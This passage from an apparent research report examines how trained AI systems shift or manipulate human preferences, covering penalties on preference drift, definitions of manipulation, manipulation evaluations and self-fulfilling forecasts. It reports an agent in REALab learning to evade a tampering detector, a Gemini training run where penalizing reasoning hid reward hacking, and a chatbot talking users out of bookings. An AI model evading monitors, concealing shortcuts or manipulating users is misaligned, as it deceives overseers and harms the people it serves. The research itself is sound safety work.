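A stronger example of a system getting around a learned penalty comes from REALab, a simulated world where an agent can move the blocks that store its feedback. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect such tampering, using labeled examples from agents that tampered and agents that had no reason to. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the predicted probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%.

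The detector seemed reliable. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. When the researchers added it to the training of an agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6% of episodes to 2%, and the detector never ended an episode by mistake.

An agent that could benefit from tampering eventually learned to get around the detector. It turned back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, instead of carrying one block all the way to its destination. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without the detector ending the episode. Standard training without a detector led to tampering in 78% of episodes. Results for standard training varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so the detector probably made little difference.

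The same detector thus failed with an agent that gained from tampering, though it had helped with one that did not. Uesato and colleagues regard detection as a possible complement to decoupled approval. By the same reasoning, a designer could first remove a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences and then penalize the drift that remains. The drift estimate would still need to be reasonably accurate, but the recommender would have less to gain from errors in the estimate. Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter conversations without first removing the incentive, and their chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about the booking.

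A penalty can also hide a behavior without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

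In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning hacking because of the penalty, although the shortcuts may have become more common for another reason. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Clicks are a recommender's visible sign that preferences have changed, so a penalty based on them could leave it free to cause shifts that don't affect clicks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of preferences explains only behavior in the moment and doesn't capture long-term preferences well. Their measure could therefore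 miss a change in someone's commitments that hasn't yet affected what the person clicks on.

### Caps and outside checks

Kanwal and Tran sketch a stricter alternative, in which the system improves a person's estimated well-being subject to fixed limits. One limit caps how far preferences may move from the course they would take under a baseline policy. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. With the equal weights that Carroll and colleagues used, for example, a shift that adds 3 points of engagement and loses 1 point on each of the other two measures still raises the total score. A cap would rule out any shift above the limit, whatever the gain. But the designer still has to estimate the shift, and a system that gains from changing people will tend to go right up to the limit, where even a small underestimate puts it over.

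Both versions therefore need some check on the human model from outside the training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, researchers trained assistants against different simulated users and then had 283 people compare the results. One assistant's reward rose as it trained with a language model instructed to play a user, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58.1% of the time. The researchers trained for helpfulness and did not measure preference shifts, but the first assistant's results show that gains against a human model can disappear with real people.

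Making the simulator larger helped when it had learned from real users, but larger role-playing simulators brought no clear improvement. On a benchmark built from real conversations, an assistant trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator fitted to real users beat the untrained assistant in 68.4% of comparisons. With a 32-billion-parameter simulator of the same kind, it won 75.0%.

The researchers could also detect the problem without recruiting anyone. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when they talked to the fitted simulator, while the assistant trained with the fitted simulator did well with every simulator. A company could apply the same test to preference shifts by estimating them with a second human model that the recommender never trained against. This would reveal errors that only the first model makes, but not errors that both models share because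 they learned from the same logs or assumed the same choice model.

Better data could make the choice model less speculative. *MIMESIS* trains on conversations in which users reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. For a recommender, such reports could help distinguish clicks people endorse from clicks they regret, provided people know their own reasons and report them honestly.

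Researchers can also measure some shifts directly. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which randomly chosen people lost access to Facebook. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarized, and reported greater well-being. Random assignment provides a baseline without a learned human model, so a recommender has no model errors to exploit. However, such an experiment reveals average effects only after a system is in use, and it takes far too long to score each action during training.

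## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

Taking people off Facebook in an experiment can show how much the platform had changed them, but not which changes were manipulation. Penalizing preference shifts doesn't answer that question either. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had to decide which preferences were "safe" before they could penalize departures from them, and any design that limits influence needs a similar decision. Teachers, therapists and propagandists all change people, so a rule that treats all their influence alike will either allow propaganda or forbid teaching.

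### Philosophical accounts

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, reviews the main accounts of manipulation and finds counterexamples to each.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, because it would change what they buy without any deliberation. But a guilt trip leaves its target able to deliberate, and most people would still call it manipulation. Extending the account to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then include dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

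Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition fits recommenders well, because few readers know how a recommender ranks articles. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the parent can see both the influence and its purpose.

According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind, as Iago does to Othello. But this account may not cover a friend who threatens to sulk unless you change your plans, because that friend isn't necessarily deceiving you.

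Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In one example, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it mainly for that reason. This account covers nagging and sulking but not Iago's manipulation of Othello, which works by deception.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both work through mistakes, because trickery produces a faulty state of mind and pressure gets people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition is possible and that cases only resemble typical manipulation to varying degrees.

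Michael Klenk's account of manipulation may suit trained systems best. He describes a manipulator as someone who doesn't care whether their method of influence shows people good reasons. A recommender rewarded for clicks has no intention to deceive, but it gets the same reward whether or not the reader had a good reason to click. By this standard, it would be manipulating even a reader who got exactly the articles she wanted. Under this account, the whole objective is manipulative, so the account doesn't help a designer separate the recommender's good influence from its bad influence.

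### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for features of manipulation that researchers could measure in an AI system. They take four from earlier definitions and find problems with each.

An incentive to influence people is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can learn manipulative habits from novels and web pages without any reward for influence, and another system may have the incentive but never learn to act on it.

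A system has intent if its behavior makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from a single random action. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When the person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. That would make a nagging teenager coercive, which seems too strong.

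A system harms a person if the person would have been better off had it not acted. Which changes are harmful is often a political question, as when a recommender moves someone's views to the left or right. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a program that orders math exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't influence them.

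The planner that saves gossip for a reader's impulsive hours has an incentive, and it arguably has intent because it searches for the schedule that gets the most clicks. The other two features, covertness and harm, are harder to judge. The reader may know that the service tries to get clicks without knowing that it holds gossip back until night, and it isn't obvious that a few regretted clicks leave her worse off. Most of the designs in this report target incentives, but a good tutor also has an incentive to change people, so incentives alone can't distinguish tutoring from propaganda.

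### Bob and the dynamic-reward decision process

Carroll, Foote and colleagues state the problem mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgments. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and an action $a$ can change both the outside world $s$ and the person:

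$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In their simplest example, Bob would come to love conspiracy videos after seeing one. At each step, the recommender either shows him a video or does nothing, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob scores these actions differently before and after his views change.

| | Show a video | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
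| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose we score each step by the views Bob holds at that step. Over three steps, showing him a video every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so converting him scores lower than leaving him alone.

Before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, Bob wants the recommender never to show him these videos, even if his views change, and afterwards he always wants them, even if he goes back to his old views. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

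The argument that converting Bob is right because it earns the most points assumes that a point is worth the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute. If the original Bob really didn't want to change, he could have given the first video a much lower score, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Eight objectives

A designer has to choose whose judgment counts at each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight choices and find a weakness in every one. In the table, the "natural course" of someone's preferences is how they would develop if the system did nothing.

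| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Gives free rein to influence, and converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks people into their old preferences, and can still change them as a side effect |
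| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step on their natural course | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still change them as a side effect |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter the natural course | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Encourages clickbait and makes the system less capable |
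| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Several existing methods resemble one of these objectives. A frozen preference model uses the initial reward, and a path-specific objective with a policy baseline uses something close to the natural shifts reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies is similar to using the final reward, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

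The initial reward protects Bob only if he starts with his original views. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the recommender keeps showing him conspiracy videos and converts him back if he loses interest by chance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the preference model later may not help, because by then Bob would ask for more conspiracy videos.

They describe how lock-in could also occur in the cooking game Overcooked. A player starts out caring only about the score and delivering soup, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences would have a reason to block the player's way to the onions, even when adding one would raise the score.

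### Unambiguous desirability

ParetoUD is Carroll, Foote and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without first defining it. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

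Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy improves on for one state of mind without being worse for another. Over three steps, Bob's two states of mind give these totals:

| Policy | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Never show a video | 30 | −300 |
| Show one video | −80 | −100 |
| Always show a video | −300 | 300 |

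Each video leaves the original Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so only the first policy passes. In general, a policy fails if it is worse than doing nothing by the standards of even one state of mind, however much the others would gain. In the paper's five worked examples, ParetoUD departs from the default action only once.

That one exception is also open to doubt. A man called Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Charlie would prefer this to inaction in every state of mind he could reach, so ParetoUD allows it. Yet he rated his situation −1 before the assistant acted and rates it −5 once he is anxious. Carroll, Foote and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. The test compares outcomes and not the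 methods used to reach them, so it can allow an assistant to frighten someone.

### One structure, two stories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. After exercising, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions affect her state of mind in the same way they affect his.

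Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But the two problems have identical rewards and transitions, so no objective calculated only from those can produce both results. The same rewards and transitions could equally describe a reluctant student who comes to love algebra or a new cult member who grows devoted to the group.

One objection is that the description leaves out too much, such as whether the videos are false or whether Diana wants to get fit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that including everything relevant would be very difficult in practice, and a social media recommender would face many such cases at once. Even with a fuller description, someone would still have to decide that false videos count against the recommender, because mathematics can only be used to work out what follows from that decision.

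### Testing the baselines on hard cases

Many designs compare people with a baseline instead of judging directly whether influence is legitimate. The next table applies three common baselines to kinds of influence that most people would want to allow. A system that must stay close to inaction or random recommendations would avoid changes that count as influence.

| Case | Inaction | Initial preferences | Random recommendations |
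|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher gets a reluctant student interested in algebra | The new interest counts as influence | The new interest earns no credit | The new interest counts as influence unless random lessons would also have produced it |
| A therapist helps a client drop a harmful way of thinking | Any improvement the client would not have made alone counts as influence | Agreeing with the harmful thoughts may score best | The effects of random advice count as natural |
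| An assistant corrects a false belief | The correction counts as influence unless the person would have learned the truth anyway | The person judges the correction while still holding the false belief | The result depends on how many of the random messages are true |
| A user asks for help changing a habit | The change they asked for counts as influence | The request counts, but a later change of mind does not | The change they asked for counts as influence |

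Inaction is also hard to define. If a user asks a chatbot whether a rumor is true, refusing to answer may strengthen the belief. For a recommender, Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several candidates for inaction, including a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. The way people would change without the system isn't always good either, since they can become more polarized on their own.

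When a person has false beliefs, a designer could score each action by what the person would want if they had correct beliefs, an option Carroll, Foote and colleagues mention. The designer would then have to know the truth and separate beliefs from preferences. That may be feasible for a question about a drug's side effects, but much less so for one about immigration.

A different problem arises when a user asks to be changed. In another example from the same paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A system that follows her initial preferences refuses, while one that follows her current preferences places the order, and both responses are defensible. But an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might have learned to soothe her worries about her health until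 she was happy with fast food. If the assistant caused her second request, that request should carry less weight.

### Asking the person

The best argument for consent is that it leaves the decision to the person whose mind would change. Judging by consent also lets us use facts that the formalism leaves out. If Diana hired the trainer to get her off the couch, and Bob never asked for conspiracy videos, we can tell the two cases apart by consent but not by the numbers.

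Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about what they want or how they behave. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, or ask them after a change whether they approve of the change.

Approval after the fact has the same weakness as the final reward, because the converted Bob would gladly approve. Consent in advance avoids this but can result from manipulation. Medical ethicists often say that a patient's consent is valid only if nobody manipulated them into giving it, so a consent test needs some independent way to recognize manipulation. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that a system can satisfy what people say they want either by respecting their choices or by shaping what they come to want, and that people's satisfaction doesn't show which it did.

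Requiring approval both before and after would protect Bob, but would also stop the trainer whenever Diana was tired. A designer could give more weight to what she said when she signed up, but would then again be deciding which of her judgments has authority. Platforms also have a conflict of interest, since many users would probably like to spend less time on them. And it would sometimes be wrong to do what the user asks, for instance if someone wanted help becoming more hateful.

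### Judging the method

A procedural test considers how the system changed someone's mind, regardless of what they ended up thinking. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies this idea to people whose moral preferences change over time. It argues that AI systems should generally follow a change that reflects well-formed preferences, but may ignore one that doesn't come from careful deliberation. Developers therefore need to know what caused the change.

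This test has the advantage of needing neither a baseline nor a choice between a person's old and new selves. Under it, a teacher could interest a reluctant student in algebra by showing what it is good for, but an assistant could not frighten Charlie into drinking more. Developers can also examine a system's methods before release, when they don't yet know its long-term effects.

True statements can still mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to take a flight and so tells you about real, recent plane crashes. Someone reading a single conversation may not notice this selective use of facts. Williams and colleagues revealed their chatbot's targeting by comparing its replies to the same message from two versions of a user.

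Some influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, or give one figure before the other, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the wording deliberately is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that although passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle which figure the surgeon should use. A recommender is in the same position, because it has to put something at the top of the page.

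A ban on manipulative methods would sometimes have bad results. In an example from the encyclopedia, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would think he was right on balance, though an honest method would have been better. A strict rule may still be safer for AI systems than letting them decide when manipulation is justified.

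### Laboratory and legal definitions

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation mainly by its method. They describe it as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. In their view, this always causes "process harm" because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. It causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the resulting change is against the person's interests.

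*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives another definition, under which a system manipulates a user if it covertly steers their beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that it hides from them.

The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5 bans subliminal and manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behavior, along with systems that exploit vulnerabilities related to age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues note that these bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. They add that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

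*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, proposed defining the Act's terms by incentive, intent and covertness. It called covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warned that relying on it can backfire. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even without intent to manipulate. This matters for trained systems because their developers may never have wanted them to manipulate anyone.

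In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans. According to the guidelines, developers may test manipulative techniques during research, because the Act generally doesn't cover a system until it reaches the market or goes into service. Before releasing a general-purpose chatbot, its provider should take proportionate measures, such as safe design, technical safeguards and giving users more control, to prevent manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm.

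The night-click planner fits Akbulut and colleagues' definition better than the EU's. It exploits a bias, which is a method they describe, though they might not call the exploitation deliberate. A few unwanted clicks each night would rarely amount to significant harm, so the EU ban probably would not apply. A chatbot that encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin would fit both definitions much better.

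### Measuring manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed the topic with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. Others read cards that also favored one side. Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by donating part of their bonus.

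The model received one of two sets of instructions, both of which gave it the same kind of secret goal. The first set told it to use specific manipulative tactics, while the second told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under the first set and 8.8% under the second.

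More manipulation did not reliably change opinions more. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed opinions more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. With investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned toward, but not at reversing them. With supplements, the version without those instructions strengthened opinions less than the cards did.

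Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's opinions, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. People's resistance may also have prompted some of the tactics.

A change in opinion doesn't show that manipulation caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because sound arguments would also raise it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also uses belief change to test whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can protect users. This makes sense when the model has a hidden aim, but the same measure would count against a tutor who corrected a student's mistake.

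Counting tactics has the opposite weakness. A developer who penalized the eight tactics during training might get a model that used them less but changed people's opinions just as much, for instance by choosing which true facts to mention.

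## Models that only predict people, and predictions that change the outcome

A designer who can't say which influence is legitimate might try to avoid the question by building a system that doesn't act on people. The designer trains a model of people only to predict accurately and doesn't let it choose actions. People read its forecasts and make their own decisions. AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. In principle, an oracle could contain a complete model of human error and use it only to make better forecasts.

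But a forecast can change what people do. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that forecasts of inflation affect what consumers buy, and forecasts of crime affect where the police go. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of the event it predicts. A model can then reduce its error either by describing the world more accurately or by making the world easier to predict.

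### When the accurate forecast scores worst

Suppose a model announces a probability $p$ that a new song will become a hit, and radio stations give more airtime to songs with higher forecasts. The announcement changes the true probability to $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$. The designer scores the model by squared error, $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a flop. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so if forecasts didn't affect outcomes, only announcing the true probability would get the best expected score.

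Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected loss into the forecast's inaccuracy and the variance of the outcome. For the song, this gives

$$\underbrace{(f(p)-p)^2}_{\text{inaccuracy}} + \underbrace{f(p)\,(1-f(p))}_{\text{variance}} = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

| Announced probability | True probability | Inaccuracy | Variance | Expected loss |
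|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only accurate announcement is 0.5, and it has the highest loss. Announcing that the song is certain to flop is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the outcome so much more predictable that the model's loss is still lower than if it had announced 0.5.

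A forecast that is still accurate after people react to it is a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that coincide when forecasts have no effect. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each prediction is scored on the outcomes it produces. Here, 0 and 1 are both optimal. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have a lower loss on the outcomes it produces. Announcing 0 is not stable, because it leads to hits 20% of the time, and 0.2 would have been a better forecast. Only 0.5 is stable.

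### Seeking influence and drifting into it

Some events have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

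so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. By this formula, the announcement with the lowest expected squared error is that a run is certain. It makes a run 94.6% likely and has a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%. A model that chose its forecasts by expected score would cause the run.

A model that developers only retrain on past outcomes behaves differently. In each round, it learns to announce how often runs followed its previous announcement. If it starts below 60%, it settles at 10%, and if it starts above 60%, it settles at 90%. It can therefore help cause runs, but not because a certain run would earn it a high score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures also lead to fixed points or close to them, including prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. They think such predictors could be safer, because their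 forecasts are accurate and accidents such as the starting point determine which fixed point they reach.

Ordinary training on recorded data produces the second kind of model. Each update moves the forecasts toward outcomes that have already happened, and takes no account of how a different forecast would have changed them. Hudson lists ways in which a predictor could come to seek influence anyway:

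- The model might carry out a search of its own, comparing possible forecasts by their expected scores.
- Developers or market competition might select among models by measured accuracy, which favors those that made the world easier to predict. Research on "auto-induced distributional shift" examines this effect.
- A model trained only on historical data might go on pursuing accuracy after release, when it knows that its forecasts have effects.
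- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates.

### Changing the scoring rule

If squared error rewards manipulation, another proper scoring rule might not. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that this hope fails in two simple models. In the "drift" model, an event has a probability $p_0$ before the forecast, and the forecast pulls it part of the way toward the announced number:

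$$f(p) = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)p_0.$$

In the "reversion" model, an extreme forecast moves the probability toward 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. In both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes $p_0$ the best report unless $p_0$ is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan also lets an auditor fine the forecaster, with an expected fine that grows with the distance between $p$ and $p_0$. Under drift and squared error, if the fine is large enough relative to the forecaster's influence, the best report is

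$$p = p_0 + \frac{\alpha(2p_0-1)}{2-4\alpha+k},$$

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0 or above 1. Here $k$ measures the size of the fine. With $p_0 = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and no fine, the forecaster announces 0.8 and the true probability becomes 0.725. With $k = 1$, it announces 0.75. A larger fine brings the report closer to 0.7 but never all the way.

If the forecaster is paid a fixed amount whatever it predicts, and is fined for dishonesty, then honesty is optimal. But the auditor then needs an independent way to tell that a forecast is dishonest, and Chan sees no clear way to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

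Oesterheld and colleagues look for rules that at least come close. For an event with two outcomes, let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an accurate forecast $p$. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the functions are smooth, its error satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The slope $f'$ measures the forecaster's influence, $G'$ measures how much the score improves when the outcome becomes more predictable, and $G''$ measures how heavily the scoring rule penalizes inaccuracy. For squared error, the best-scoring report can be wrong by up to half the slope. A forecaster that moves the true probability by 0.4 points for each point in its forecast might therefore be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

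To make the error small everywhere, the designer needs a rule whose $G''$ is always much larger than its $G'$. Exponential functions have this property. If the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, some rule of this kind will bring the best report as close to accurate as the designer likes. However, the incentive to be accurate then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might learn almost nothing about events near 1/2. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. Such a rule also favors either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so it could still reward a forecast of a bank run that is both accurate and self-fulfilling.

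With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Under any proper scoring rule, there are situations where the best report is wrong by at least some minimum amount, and when influence is small, that minimum grows at least in proportion to the influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the quadratic scoring rule, which is closely related to squared error, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulations used simple linear effects, so they are weak evidence of how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

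### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the effect of the forecast from the score. Most of the time, their "counterfactual oracle" gives an answer, receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads it. Occasionally an "erasure" happens instead. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If $E$ stands for an erasure, $F$ for the quantity in question and $o$ for the answer, the reward is

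$$R = I_E\,S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads it. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the answers with readers never earn reward. Decoupled approval works in a similar way, by withholding credit from the action that has the effect.

The drawback is that people get a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased before anyone saw them, but stayed high when they were published. For the most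 profitable company, the correct counterfactual forecast is 25, but publishing it raises the profit to 32.5. A published forecast of 43.75 would be accurate, but a counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for giving it.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it may be the right kind for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. For example, a bank can act on a prediction of how many customers would default if nobody warned the bank. The paper also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

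In the original version, feedback also comes only from erasures, so someone has to be able to measure the outcome after each one. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must still test the treatment without having seen the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might predict that they would, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

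As an alternative, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose letting people read every answer but limiting the oracle to a short list of safe ones, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. This leaves little room for persuasion, but if the oracle is rewarded for naming the stock that will rise most, and investors buy whatever it names, it can still earn that reward by causing the rise.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do next

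A forecast usually affects an event through some action that people take in response. Boeken and colleagues therefore have the model forecast the outcome separately for each possible action. In one example, officials impose social distancing if a model gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases, and distancing always prevents the cases. No single forecast can be accurate, because a high one leads to few cases and a low one leads to many. But the model can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both, the correct forecast for each action no longer depends on which forecast the model gives.

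This guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that it earns the most reward. Suppose one treatment works 50% of the time and another works 25% of the time, and a hospital picks whichever the model rates higher. A model that predicts both rates correctly has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it instead predicts that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the hospital picks the worse one, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the chosen treatment is accurate, and nobody tests the false one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of steering in general.

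They describe two ways around the problem. One is to reward the model according to how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This encourages the model to recommend the best treatment, but someone has to define a good outcome, and the reward gives the model an incentive to bring about certain outcomes, which the predict-only proposal was supposed to avoid.

The other is to estimate the variance of the outcome and subtract it from the loss. For the hit song, this leaves only the inaccuracy, $(0.2-0.4p)^2$, so 0.5 becomes the best announcement. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action that people take after the same forecast. A music platform might get these from similar songs, but nobody can rerun an election. Subtracting the variance also doesn't help choose between fixed points. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both receive a perfect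 score.

#### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson has at least two models make conditional forecasts and scores each one by how much better it does than the others. If a model steers the hospital toward a more predictable treatment, the other models' forecasts become easier too, so steering doesn't raise its score.

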